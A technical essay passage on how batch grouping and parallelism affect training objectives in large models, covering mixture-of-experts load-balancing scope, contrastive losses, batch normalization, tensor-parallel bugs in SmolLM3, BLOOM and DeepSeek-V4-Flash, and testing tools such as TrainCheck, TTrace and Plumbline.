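The left side is the product computed on each micro-batch and then averaged. The product for the whole batch is $\bar a\,\bar b$. No choice of divisor removes the covariance, because it comes from real differences between the micro-batches.

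### The load-balancing loss

The most important current example is in mixture-of-experts models. Without any correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, and the GPUs that hold them slow down all the others. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss to the prediction loss, multiplied by a small coefficient such as 0.001. For a layer with $N_E$ experts it is

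$$L_{\text{bal}}=N_E\sum_{i=1}^{N_E}f_i\,p_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of routing choices that went to expert $i$ and $p_i$ is the average probability that the router gave to that expert. Even use of the experts gives a loss of 1. If the router is certain and sends everything to one expert, the loss is $N_E$.

The formula does not specify which tokens to count. With $f_i^j$ and $p_i^j$ for the values in micro-batch $j$, and bars for averages over the global batch, the two common versions are

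$$L_{\text{micro}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}N_E\sum_i f_i^j\,p_i^j,\qquad L_{\text{global}}=N_E\sum_i\bar f_i\,\bar p_i.$$

Suppose a layer has two experts and the batch has two micro-batches, one of code and one of prose. The router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the prose to expert 2, with probability 1 in each case.

| Tokens counted | $f_1,\ f_2$ | $p_1,\ p_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code micro-batch | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 |
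| Prose micro-batch | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Both together | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 |

The micro-batch loss is 2, the worst possible value. The global loss is 1. When the router is certain, $f_i=p_i$, so the loss is $N_E\sum_i f_i^2$, which has a minimum of 1. To bring the micro-batch loss down to 1, the router would have to send half the code to the prose expert and half the prose to the code expert.

The two versions also have different gradients. The implementation treats the counts $f_i$ as constants, so gradients flow only through the probabilities. Suppose the router sends all the code tokens to expert 1, giving it a probability of 0.9 on each. The local loss on the code is then $2(1\times0.9+0\times0.1)=1.8$, and training can lower it by making expert 1 less likely. With global counts, the code tokens contribute $2(\tfrac12\times0.9+\tfrac12\times0.1)=1$, which is the same for any two probabilities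 that add up to 1, so the global loss gives the router no gradient on these tokens.

Strictly, neither version's updates follow a gradient. Over the whole data set, $f_i$ changes gradually with the parameters, but the code treats it as a constant. It therefore keeps $f_i\nabla p_i$ and omits $p_i\nabla f_i$, and the result is in general not the gradient of any function.

Using global counts takes little communication. Since the probabilities enter the formula linearly,

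$$L_{\text{global}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}N_E\sum_i\bar f_i\,p_i^j,$$

and each rank can combine its own probabilities with the shared counts. The ranks exchange only one number per expert in each layer.

### What changed when Qiu and colleagues widened the count

In January 2025, Qiu, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training frameworks, including Megatron-Core and DeepSpeed-MoE, computed this loss on each micro-batch. In a large run, a micro-batch may hold only a few sequences, often from a single domain, so the loss nearly requires every document to use all the experts equally.

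They trained models of three sizes and varied how many sequences went into the count. In the table below, each arrow goes from the result with micro-batch counting to the result with the widest count they tried. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Parameters (total / active) | Training tokens | Sequences counted | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
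| 3.4B / 0.6B | 120B | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 400B | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15B / 2.54B | 400B | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43B / 6.6B | 120B | 8 → 128, plus a buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

Perplexity fell by 1.4% to 3%. The benchmark scores are noisier. For example, the small model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 28.8% on GSM8K with a count over 128 sequences, but only 25.4% with 512. Qiu and colleagues don't report a spread over random seeds, so I would put more weight on perplexity, which improved in every row. The gain is also large for the computation it adds. Counting over 8 sequences instead of 2 helped the small model more than using six experts per token instead of four, which adds 50% to the experts' computation.

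The experts also became more specialized with global counts. With micro-batch counts, the models used nearly the same experts for English literature, code and mathematics, and no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15. With global counts, many experts had a frequency above 0.2 on mathematics.

Nearly all of the gain from a wider count comes from mixing domains, and very little comes from the less noisy estimate of $f_i$ that more tokens provide. Qiu and colleagues tested this by pooling the routing choices from all ranks and drawing a random sample of tokens that was as mixed as the global batch but only as large as one micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041 with this sample, 8.038 with the full global count and 8.167 with the ordinary micro-batch count. In a longer run, the three figures were 7.214, 7.198 and 7.383.

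Retuning the coefficient of the micro-batch loss does not make up for the loss's wrong scope, so the problem is not just that it is too strong. Cutting the coefficient from 0.008 to 0.004 only lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it to 0.001 gave 8.159.

Timing matters as well. These runs lasted 100,000 steps:

| Sequences counted | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
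| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Models that switched from the narrow count to the wide one never caught up with a model that used the wide count throughout, even when they switched a tenth of the way through training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that routers settle early in training. Switching from the wide count to the narrow one halfway through lost almost all the benefit. An engineer who accidentally changes the scope of the count when moving a run to other hardware could therefore do lasting damage, even though the prediction loss might rise by only a few hundredths.

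The global count made the 43-billion-parameter model 5.8% slower, at 1.64 seconds per step instead of 1.55. Communication accounts for about 1%, according to Qiu and colleagues, and most of the rest comes from uneven work within individual micro-batches, since the other GPUs must wait for one with a popular expert to finish. Adding back a micro-batch loss with 1% of the weight of the global loss cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

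### Counting across accumulation steps

With gradient accumulation, the loss for a step's first micro-batch is computed before the later ones have passed through the model, so their counts are not yet available. Qiu and colleagues approximate the global count with a buffer that adds up the counts so far and resets after each optimizer step. In the two-expert example, suppose one GPU processes the code first and the prose second. The first loss uses counts from the code alone and is 2, while the second uses counts from both and is 1, so the average is 1.5. Reversing the order gives the same average, but the loss then pushes the prose, rather than the code, to spread across the experts.

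*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on the software behind the Olmo models, distinguishes five possible scopes under the heading "Load-Balancing Scope Is Part of the Training Objective". It describes running counts as an approximation. The exact version, which Olmo-core does not implement, needs the final counts from every rank and every accumulation step before any backward pass through this loss, so the code must delay those passes, keep their intermediate results in memory or run the routing once in advance.

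In a 2026 production run, JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 32 machines with eight GPUs each, then moved it to 16 machines about halfway through. The logged balancing loss dropped noticeably, although the global batch stayed the same. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, attribute the drop to the running counts, which got closer to the true distribution before resetting because half as many ranks needed twice as many accumulation steps. They report no material effect on training quality.

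This explanation works if each rank keeps its own counts. Call the amount by which the loss exceeds its value on the full data the excess. If micro-batches are independent draws, counting over $k$ of them reduces the excess to $1/k$ of its value for a single micro-batch. In this setup, a step went from 8 passes to 16, so the average of $1/k$ over the step's passes fell from 0.34 to 0.21. But if all the ranks pool their counts, halving the number of ranks also halves the number of sequences in each pass, which doubles the excess for a single micro-batch. The average excess would then rise by about a quarter, and something else would have to explain the drop.

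### Practice in 2026

Developers now use several scopes. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), a study of routing in models that handle images and text, lists OpenMoE as an early model that balances each micro-batch and Qwen3 as one that balances the global batch. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL instead add a bias to each expert's score and raise or lower it according to how many tokens the expert has received. This removes the extra loss, but developers still have to choose a scope because the software counts tokens over some group. When Qiu and colleagues tried the bias method on their smallest model, perplexity fell from 8.521 with counts over 4 sequences to 8.080 with counts over 512.

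Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon made the most systematic comparison in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026). They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts to measure how far each expert had specialized in a language. Across 98 configurations, the number of sequences over which they counted expert use mattered more than which of four balancing methods they used. They then trained models of 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, counting over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. All of these models balanced their experts about equally well, but validation loss fell with each increase in the number of sequences, most of all on specialized text such as mathematics.

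For some designs, balancing within each micro-batch does more than slightly reduce quality. *EMO* (2026) describes a model that has to route each document's tokens consistently. Micro-batch balancing works directly against that constraint and made training unstable, while balancing across data-parallel ranks kept it stable.

Kojic and colleagues found that balancing each sequence gave a slightly better loss than global balancing on short runs, but they chose global balancing anyway for its flexibility. Falke and colleagues offer a possible reason to discount short runs. When they trained their small models on an ordinary mix of data, validation loss did not show the differences in specialization that were clear on the eight-language mix. This doesn't fully settle the matter, since Qiu and colleagues saw gains after 120 billion tokens, and how well a sequence already mixes topics presumably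 matters too.

Even an exact count over the global batch depends on that batch's size. *$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) argues that with small batches the usual loss forces the router to balance every batch, when the aim is to balance the data as a whole. It proposes a loss that targets the whole distribution. In large language-model runs, the difference between balancing the global batch and balancing the whole distribution is probably small, since Qiu and colleagues' gains from balancing over more sequences slowed beyond 128.

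The logged value of the loss is weak evidence that the experts are in balance. Microsoft Research's *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) explains that the loss equals 1 whenever either the counts or the average probabilities are even. The model in the report sends each token to one of 96 experts and uses the global loss. In early experiments, its lowest layer had nearly even probabilities and a loss close to the ideal value, but one expert received almost no tokens and another received about three times its fair share. This can happen when the router gives all experts similar probabilities for each token, because small differences still decide the route and can repeatedly send tokens to the same few experts.

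### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

Some developers also set a hard limit on how many tokens an expert may process. If a group has $T$ tokens and each token goes to $k$ experts, the usual limit is

$$\text{capacity}=c\,\frac{kT}{N_E},$$

where $c$ is the capacity factor. At $c=1$ each expert has room for exactly its fair share. The layer drops any tokens over the limit, which means that they skip the expert and continue unchanged to the next layer through the residual connection.

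Suppose again that one micro-batch is code and the other is prose, with 100 tokens each, and that $c=1$. If the training program applies the limit to each micro-batch separately, an expert can take 50 tokens. Expert 1 gets 100 code tokens and drops 50, expert 2 does the same with the prose, and half the tokens in the batch are not processed by their expert. If the limit covers both micro-batches together, each expert can take 100 tokens and drops none. Shuffling the examples so that each micro-batch is half code and half prose also prevents drops, even when the limit applies to each micro-batch separately.

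Dropping a token changes more than an added penalty does, because the token passes through a different function and the expert learns nothing from it. The token's prediction loss therefore depends on which other tokens were in its group. Larger capacity factors drop fewer tokens but use more memory. In this example, $c=1.5$ still drops a quarter of the tokens and $c=2$ drops none.

NVIDIA's software now processes every token by default. It offers capacity limits as an option, mainly to keep memory use predictable early in training, when the router is still poor. Kojic and colleagues also chose not to drop any tokens. In short tests, they found no meaningful difference in quality between capacity factors from 1.0 to 1.5. Training steps without dropping were initially about 15% slower than steps with a capacity factor of 1.5.

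Falke and colleagues found a larger effect. Tighter limits reduced the specialization that any of their models reached and reversed the ranking of balancing scopes. Without limits, the best models balanced over many sequences. Under strict limits, the lowest loss came from strong balancing over few sequences, because only that kept local loads small enough to avoid drops. A developer who widens the balancing scope but keeps a tight local limit may therefore get no benefit, or even a worse model. Routing can also differ between the engine that samples text and the engine that trains on it, which matters in reinforcement learning.

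### Contrastive losses

Contrastive learning trains a model to match related items, such as a question and the passage that answers it, or an image and its caption. Search systems and image-text models depend on it. The model turns each item into a vector, and the loss rewards a high similarity between matching vectors compared with all the others in the batch. For questions $s_i$ with encoder $f$, passages $t_j$ with encoder $g$, and $t_i$ as the match for $s_i$,

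$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(f(s_i)^{\top}g(t_i)\big)}{\sum_{j\in\text{batch}}\exp\!\big(f(s_i)^{\top}g(t_j)\big)}.$$

The sum in the denominator covers every passage in the batch. The non-matching ones are called negatives, and the model learns by telling the match apart from them. Differentiating with respect to the question's vector gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f(s_i)}=-\Big(g(t_i)-\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,g(t_j)\Big),$$

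where $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to passage $j$. The update pulls the question toward its match and pushes it away from a weighted average of all the passages. Removing some passages changes both the average and the weights on those that remain.

In contrastive training, plain gradient accumulation removes most of the wrong answers that each example is compared with. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, trained a passage-search model with 128 questions per batch, each with one correct passage and one misleading one. With the full batch, the model picks the right passage for each question from 256. Their GPU had memory for only 8 questions, and in a chunk of 8 the model picks from 16. A model that gives every passage equal probability has a loss of $\log 256\approx5.5$ in the first case and $\log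 16\approx2.8$ in the second. Adding up the gradients from 16 chunks uses all 128 questions but still trains the model on the easier task.

Gao and colleagues' fix relies on the chain rule. For the parameters $\Theta$ of the question encoder,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\Theta}=\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial f(s_i)}{\partial\Theta},\qquad u_i=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(s_i)}.$$

Only $u_i$ depends on the rest of the batch, and computing it requires just the vectors, which are small. The method first runs the encoders on every chunk and keeps only the vectors. It then computes the full-batch loss from them and stores the gradient $u_i$ for each vector. Finally, it reruns the encoders one chunk at a time and backpropagates the stored gradients through them. The accumulated gradient equals the full-batch gradient if the second run reproduces the vectors from the first, so any dropout must drop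 the same units in both runs. The extra pass adds about 20% to the running time.

They measured how often a correct passage appeared among the top results:

| Method on one GPU | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update after every 8 questions | 59.3% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| Accumulate 16 chunks of 8 | 64.3% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| Stored gradients, full batch of 128 | 68.6% | 79.3% | 86.0% |

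Accumulation lost 4.3 points on the top 5, 2.1 on the top 20 and 1.1 on the top 100. The original eight-GPU run of the same model scored 78.4% on the top 20, and Gao and colleagues attribute the 0.9-point gap between that score and their own full-batch result to randomness. The top-5 loss is well beyond that gap, but the top-100 loss is not clearly beyond it.

If each GPU uses only its own passages as negatives, adding GPUs while keeping the global batch fixed makes the task easier, because each question is compared with fewer negatives. The standard solution is for the GPUs to exchange their vectors before computing the loss. In Gao and colleagues' version, every GPU computes the loss for all the questions and then keeps the gradients for its own vectors. If it computed the loss for only its own questions, it would miss part of the gradient, because its passages also serve as negatives for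 questions on other GPUs.

Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, used a similar two-pass method to train an image-text model with 65,536 pairs per batch. To save more memory, they added each micro-batch's gradient directly to Adam's running averages. That works for the average of the gradients but not for the average of their squares, since the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. They had to estimate the difference from the variation between devices, so the update was approximate even though the gradients from the loss were exact. They also found that the two-pass method could not reproduce the batch normalization layers in their image encoder.

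### Batch normalization on each device

Batch normalization was a standard part of image models in the late 2010s. For each feature $x$, the layer computes

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that feature over a batch, and the model learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Under data parallelism, the software usually computes the mean and variance on each device separately.

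Suppose one device holds two examples with feature values 1 and 3, and another holds two with 9 and 11. Normalizing on each device separately gives −1 and 1 on both, so the layer's output is the same for 3 and 11. Normalizing over all four gives about −1.2, −0.7, 0.7 and 1.2. The loss formula may still be a plain mean over examples, but each example's prediction depends on which examples it is normalized with. Pham and colleagues warn that the discrepancy can become very large when micro-batches are much smaller than the global batch.

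In contrastive learning, per-device statistics also gave the model a shortcut. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image and trains the model to match them. Both copies were on the same device, so the same local mean and variance affected both. A model that detects this shared effect can narrow down the candidates without recognizing anything in the images. With 4,096 images on 128 processor cores, each copy has 8,191 possible partners, but only 63 are on its own core. Using this shortcut would raise accuracy on the matching task while the model learned less about images.

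Chen and colleagues removed the leak by computing the mean and variance across all devices. MoCo, another contrastive method, shuffled examples among devices so that the two copies no longer shared statistics. Another option was layer normalization, which computes its statistics within each example.

This problem no longer affects language models, because transformers use layer normalization or the related RMSNorm, and neither depends on the other examples in the batch. Vision Transformers avoid it the same way. It still affects convolutional image models that keep batch normalization, such as ResNets, and hybrids like the CoAtNet encoder that Pham and colleagues used. Anyone who retrains one of these models on a different number of GPUs has to keep both the global batch size and the number of examples used to compute each mean and variance the same.

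## Errors when one layer is split across devices, and the tests that find them

Tensor parallelism divides a layer's weights and keeps the examples together, so it avoids the grouping problems of load balancing and batch normalization. But a split layer matches the same layer on one GPU only if the code handles two kinds of weight differently. Each rank holds a different piece of the large matrices and a full copy of the small weights, such as those of the normalization layers.

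| | Split weights | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Different on each rank | The same on every rank |
| Gradient | Each rank keeps the part for its own piece | Every rank needs the same total |
| Length of the gradient, for clipping | Add up the pieces from all ranks | Count one copy |
| Clipping factor | The same on every rank | The same on every rank |

A program that breaks one of these rules usually keeps running.

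### SmolLM3 and the shared random seed

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens. It did not fit in one GPU's memory, so the engineers split each layer across two. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the code gave both ranks the same random seed. When the ranks drew their starting weights, the two halves of a split matrix therefore got the same numbers. In the notation used earlier, $A_1=A_2$ and $B_1=B_2$, and the block returns

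$$\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_1)\,B_1+\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_2)\,B_2=2\,\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_1)\,B_1.$$

In the ideal case, the two halves stay identical throughout training, because both ranks receive the same input $X$ and the same gradient from the layers above and so compute the same update. The layer then has only half as many distinct units as its size suggests, or an eighth as many with eight ranks. In practice, small numerical differences between GPUs may make the halves differ slightly, and Hugging Face describes the weights only as correlated. Still, the model performed about as well as SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is consistent with the layer having fewer distinct units.

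The fault changed the starting weights but not the objective, because the code computed the correct gradient of the stated loss at any given weights.

Hugging Face noticed the problem after about 1 trillion tokens, roughly two days into the run. The loss curve looked normal, but the model's benchmark scores were lower than those of intermediate versions of the smaller SmolLM2 at the same stage. The engineers had already tested each change to the architecture and the data, so few possible causes remained. One was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had not needed. Their 3-billion-parameter test runs had used it, but both models in each comparison had the same fault, so the results looked reasonable.

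To check, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the SmolLM3 recipe with and without tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism gave a higher loss and lower benchmark scores throughout. Adding each rank's number to the seed made the two versions match. The engineers found and fixed the fault within a day of seeing the gap, but they restarted the run, which threw away about 9% of the planned tokens, or two days on 384 GPUs (about 18,000 GPU-hours). They expected that without the fix, the run would have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

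### BLOOM and the layer norms that drifted apart

In BLOOM-176B, each tensor-parallel rank keeps a copy of the layer-norm weights, which make up less than 1% of the model. The copies start equal and receive the same gradient $g$, so they stay equal as long as every rank processes $g$ in the same way.

*Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describes a training run in which copies of the same weights stopped matching. A bug in the run's optimizer, which came from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, clipped the gradients of copied weights on the first rank only. Whenever clipping took effect, the first rank used $\kappa g$ and the others used $g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\kappa$ is the clipping factor. If the gradient's norm was four times the threshold, $\kappa$ was 1/4. Adam nearly cancels a constant factor, but $\kappa$ changes from step to step, so the copies drifted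 apart.

A plausible cause is that the clipping step mistakenly followed a rule meant for measuring the gradient's length, where the code has to count copied weights on only one rank. DeepSpeed's list of optimizer changes includes "Also clip all tp rank parameters", which is probably the fix.

Each rank kept using its own version of the layer norms, and the logged loss, which was computed with those mismatched versions, looked normal. The conflict appears only when engineers merge the ranks' pieces into one file, which holds one copy of each weight. They do this at the end of training or when they change the number of tensor-parallel ranks.

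Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model with four tensor-parallel ranks. Merging the weights raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 iterations and by 4.7% after 4,000, which is large for weights that make up so little of a model. They do not give a comparable figure for BLOOM.

The BLOOM engineers found the drift by luck after 10 days, while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues report in one passage that the repair took 9 more days, and in another that it took 12 days.

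In March 2022, *Sync layer norm* (thomasw21, 2022) proposed a workaround that averaged the copies of the layer norm weights on every forward pass. The first draft would have introduced a new error, because adding up the copies also overwrote each stored weight with the sum. Four copies of the number 1 would all have become 4. A test that resumed a saved run crashed, and the next draft added up duplicates of the weights instead.

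This fault did change what the code was training. The starting point and the loss formula were correct, but the updates were not the gradient of the loss for the stated model, which has one copy of each layer norm. The updates were also not, in general, the gradient of any function of the separate copies, because the ranks scaled the same gradient differently.

The length of the gradient can also be computed incorrectly. Suppose four ranks each hold split weights whose gradients have a squared length of 0.25, and the weights copied to every rank add 0.21. The correct length is $\sqrt{1.21}=1.1$, so a clipping threshold of 1 gives a clipping factor of 0.91. Counting the copied weights four times gives a length of 1.36 and a factor of 0.74. Counting only the first rank's split weights gives a length of 0.68 and a factor of 1. DeepSpeed's *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect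 grad_norm* corrected an error of this type. The code had joined the gradients of both kinds of weight into one long array, so a single label could not mark which ones to count.

### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the gradient added up twice

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, report a fault in the code for training DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model. Its attention layers rescale their query vectors, which help to determine how much each token draws on the others, and then multiply them by a small set of learned weights. In the usual layout, each tensor-parallel rank has a copy of these weights and applies them to its own share of the queries. Each of the eight ranks then computes only part of the gradient, $g_r$, and the ranks have to add the parts once. The faulty code added them twice:

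$$G=\sum_{r=1}^{8}g_r,\qquad \sum_{r=1}^{8}G=8G.$$

After the first addition, every rank holds the complete gradient $G$, so the second addition sums eight copies and gives $8G$. The factor equals the number of ranks, so it would be 2 with two ranks, and the fault would disappear on a single GPU.

Unlike the BLOOM fault, this one keeps the copies equal, because every rank applies the same wrong gradient. Wen and colleagues found it by testing one training step before anyone committed GPUs to a long run, so it wasted little compute. They did not measure how it would have affected a finished model.

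As in the earlier example of a gradient doubled on one rank, the update still points downhill on the stated loss, although strictly it is not the gradient of any function. Measuring the affected weights in units $\sqrt8$ times as large turns the update into an ordinary gradient of the same loss. In practice, the fault gives one group of weights the wrong step size and leaves the objective and the starting point unchanged.

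### Why SGD and Adam react differently

Under SGD, multiplying a gradient by 8 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate $\eta$ by 8. Suppose the loss along one weight is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, with its minimum at zero. A step with the correct gradient multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$, and a step with the faulty gradient multiplies it by $1-8\eta h$. If $\eta h=0.1$, the factors are 0.9 and 0.2, so the faulty run reaches the minimum sooner. If $\eta h=0.5$, the factors are 0.5 and −3, so the correct run halves $\theta$ at every step, while the faulty run triples it and flips its sign.

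Adam divides by a running average that grows along with the gradient. If every gradient for a weight is $c$ times too large from the start of the run, $\hat m$ becomes $c\hat m$ and $\hat v$ becomes $c^2\hat v$, so the step is

$$\eta\,\frac{c\,\hat m}{c\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}=\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon/c}.$$

The fault's only effect is equivalent to reducing $\varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ and a typical gradient of $10^{-6}$, an eightfold error in the gradient makes the step less than 1% larger. The effect grows as gradients shrink. The step is 1.8 times too large at $10^{-8}$ and 4.9 times too large at $10^{-9}$, and this factor approaches 8 as the gradient approaches zero.

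The cancellation also works only if the factor stays constant. If an engineer moves a run from one tensor-parallel rank to eight halfway through training, the fault appears at that point, and Adam's average of gradients adapts to it faster than its average of squared gradients. For a steady gradient with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, updates to the affected weights grow to about 4.8 times their normal size after about 20 steps, then shrink back. With $\beta_2=0.95$, they peak at only about 1.1 times their normal size.

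Clipping spreads the error to other weights. If the affected weights supply a share $q$ of the gradient's squared length, the measured length is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{1+63q}$. For $q=1\%$ that is 1.28, so on steps where clipping takes effect, every other weight receives 78% of the gradient it should. For $q=0.1\%$ the factor is 1.03. Adam would compensate for a constant reduction, but this one occurs only on the steps where clipping applies.

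### Learning rules from programs that work

None of these three faults showed up in the logged loss. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent faults with known causes and traced about a third each to users' own code and training frameworks, and the rest mostly to mathematical routines, hardware and compilers. Because the causes vary, testing for one known mistake at a time leaves most silent faults undetected.

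The tool TrainCheck looks for rules that hold in working programs and then checks them in new runs. It records function calls and weights during a few short runs. To save space, it stores each array as a hash, a short code that changes if the contents do. From these records it generates candidate rules, such as "these two arrays are always equal" or "this function always calls that one". It keeps a rule only if it can find a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from the cases where it fails.

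For the BLOOM fault, the proposed rule is that two weight arrays are equal. Most arrays in a model differ, so the rule fails 38 times for every time it holds, and a filter based on frequency would discard it. TrainCheck instead restricts the rule to the conditions that the equal pairs share: the two arrays have the same name, are on different tensor-parallel ranks, and are labelled by the software as unsplit. A run on two GPUs was enough to learn this restricted rule.

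Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck by reproducing 20 real silent faults. It detected 18 of them, each within one iteration of the first error. In the BLOOM case, clipping first went wrong in the second iteration and TrainCheck reported the error in the third. Detectors based on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught 2 of the 20. The two faults that TrainCheck missed were a miscalculated number of training steps and corrupted data inside a function that saves checkpoints.

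When TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six similar programs, its false-alarm rate on programs without known bugs was below 2%. If that rate is a percentage of the rules, a set of 8,000 could still raise up to 160 false alarms. The tool usually slowed training by less than 2%, although one toy model ran 1.6 times slower. Jiang and colleagues took these measurements on servers with at most eight GPUs, so the slowdown on a large cluster is less certain.

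Rules of this type can only cover features that the sample programs use. Only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained a mixture-of-experts model, so TrainCheck would often learn no rules about experts from a random selection of them. An equality rule also can't detect a mistake that every rank makes in the same way. It would catch the BLOOM fault but miss the query-normalization fault, where all eight copies stay equal.

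### Comparing tensors with a run on one GPU

Detecting a mistake that all ranks share requires a correct value to compare with. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, get one by running a small version of the model on a single GPU, where there is no communication to get wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the single-GPU program twice, the second time with inputs altered by about one rounding error. The differences between these runs show how far rounding alone can move each tensor (an array of numbers inside the model), and they set its threshold.
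2. Give the distributed program the same weights and data, and run it for one iteration.
3. Reassemble each full tensor from the pieces on different ranks, and check that no piece is missing or overlaps another.
4. Flag any tensor whose relative difference from the single-GPU version, $\lVert A-B\rVert/\lVert A\rVert$, is above its threshold.

Each tensor needs its own threshold because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and are much larger in bf16 or fp8 than in fp32. An early mistake can make every later tensor look wrong. To find the source, TTrace reruns the comparison and gives each module, such as an attention layer, the same clean inputs in both programs. Only the faulty module then produces a different output.

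In one example, a mistake under tensor parallelism selected the wrong word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The loss took 4,000 iterations, more than six hours, to differ from the correct loss by 3%. TTrace, a testing tool, can detect the error in one iteration. It found 11 known faults and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training framework.

A mathematical proof would avoid thresholds. TrainVerify, which Wen and colleagues list among the systems closest to their own, proves that a parallel execution plan is equivalent to the single-device plan. With the query-normalization fault, a proof attempt would fail whatever the data, because the single-device plan gives $\sum_r g_r$ and the faulty parallel plan gives $8\sum_r g_r$.

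Jiang, Fu and colleagues considered a similar approach for TTrace and rejected it. A program that calls custom GPU code is hard to translate into formulas, and deciding whether two formulas with exponentials are equal can take far too long. A proof in exact arithmetic also does not account for rounding, and it can miss errors in the GPU code that carries out the plan.

### Plumbline's independent reference

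Comparing two runs of the same framework can miss a fault in code that both runs use. This is most likely with newly released models, because the framework's developers have only just written the code for their unusual layers. Plumbline, a testing system Amazon uses in production, instead compares the framework with the model's published code.

To test a single training step, Plumbline takes the first few layers of the released model, with their real weights, and includes enough layers to cover every type. The framework trains them for one step under the standard settings, and then with one supported setting changed at a time, such as the number of tensor-parallel ranks. The reference code runs in fp32 on a CPU, so it shares no GPU code or parallel layout with the framework. It also processes each document separately instead of packing several into one sequence.

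Plumbline then compares gradients for each group of parameters, such as the attention weights or the experts. With $g$ for the framework's gradient and $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference gradient, a group fails if

$$s=\frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}>4\max(F_1,F_2).$$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are noise floors. $F_1$ is the difference between two runs with unchanged settings, and $F_2$ is the difference between running the reference in bf16 and in fp32.

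Wen and colleagues checked the limit of 4 on three models in three frameworks. Where they knew of no defect, the unchanged settings never gave a difference above 3.44 times the larger noise floor, which is useful evidence that the limit rarely raises false alarms. Where a step had a known defect and failed the test, the difference was at least 4.35 times the floor. This is limited evidence that the test catches defects, because every step that fails is above 4 by definition, and the figure leaves out any defective step that passed.

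Other tests cover the rest of a run. One recomputes the loss from the framework's outputs and checks that it is a mean over all supervised tokens across ranks and accumulation steps, so it should catch the faulty divisor that Unsloth reported. Another checks the tokens and the loss mask (which tokens count toward the loss) for every row of the training data. Plumbline also fills every parameter with "not a number" before loading a model, so any parameter the loading code skips is obvious.

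### What the tests found in new models

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline on five recent mixture-of-experts models in three frameworks. A coding agent ran the tests, and a person confirmed each finding. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent:

| Problem | Total | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens or loss masks | 12 | 11 |
| Layers that fail under parallelism, packing or different GPU code | 14 | 6 |
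| Failures at particular sequence lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Lost or misapplied optimizer updates | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong state after resuming a run | 5 | 5 |
| Damage when converting saved weights | 10 | 5 |
| Multi-node jobs that hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 |

The row that includes parallelism also covers packing and GPU code, so parallelism accounts for at most 6 of the 32 silent problems. Wrong tokens and masks account for 11, and they change the objective directly because the loss then covers different text. For example, the mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. In one problem in the optimizer row, most of the sampled bf16 weights didn't change when they should have.

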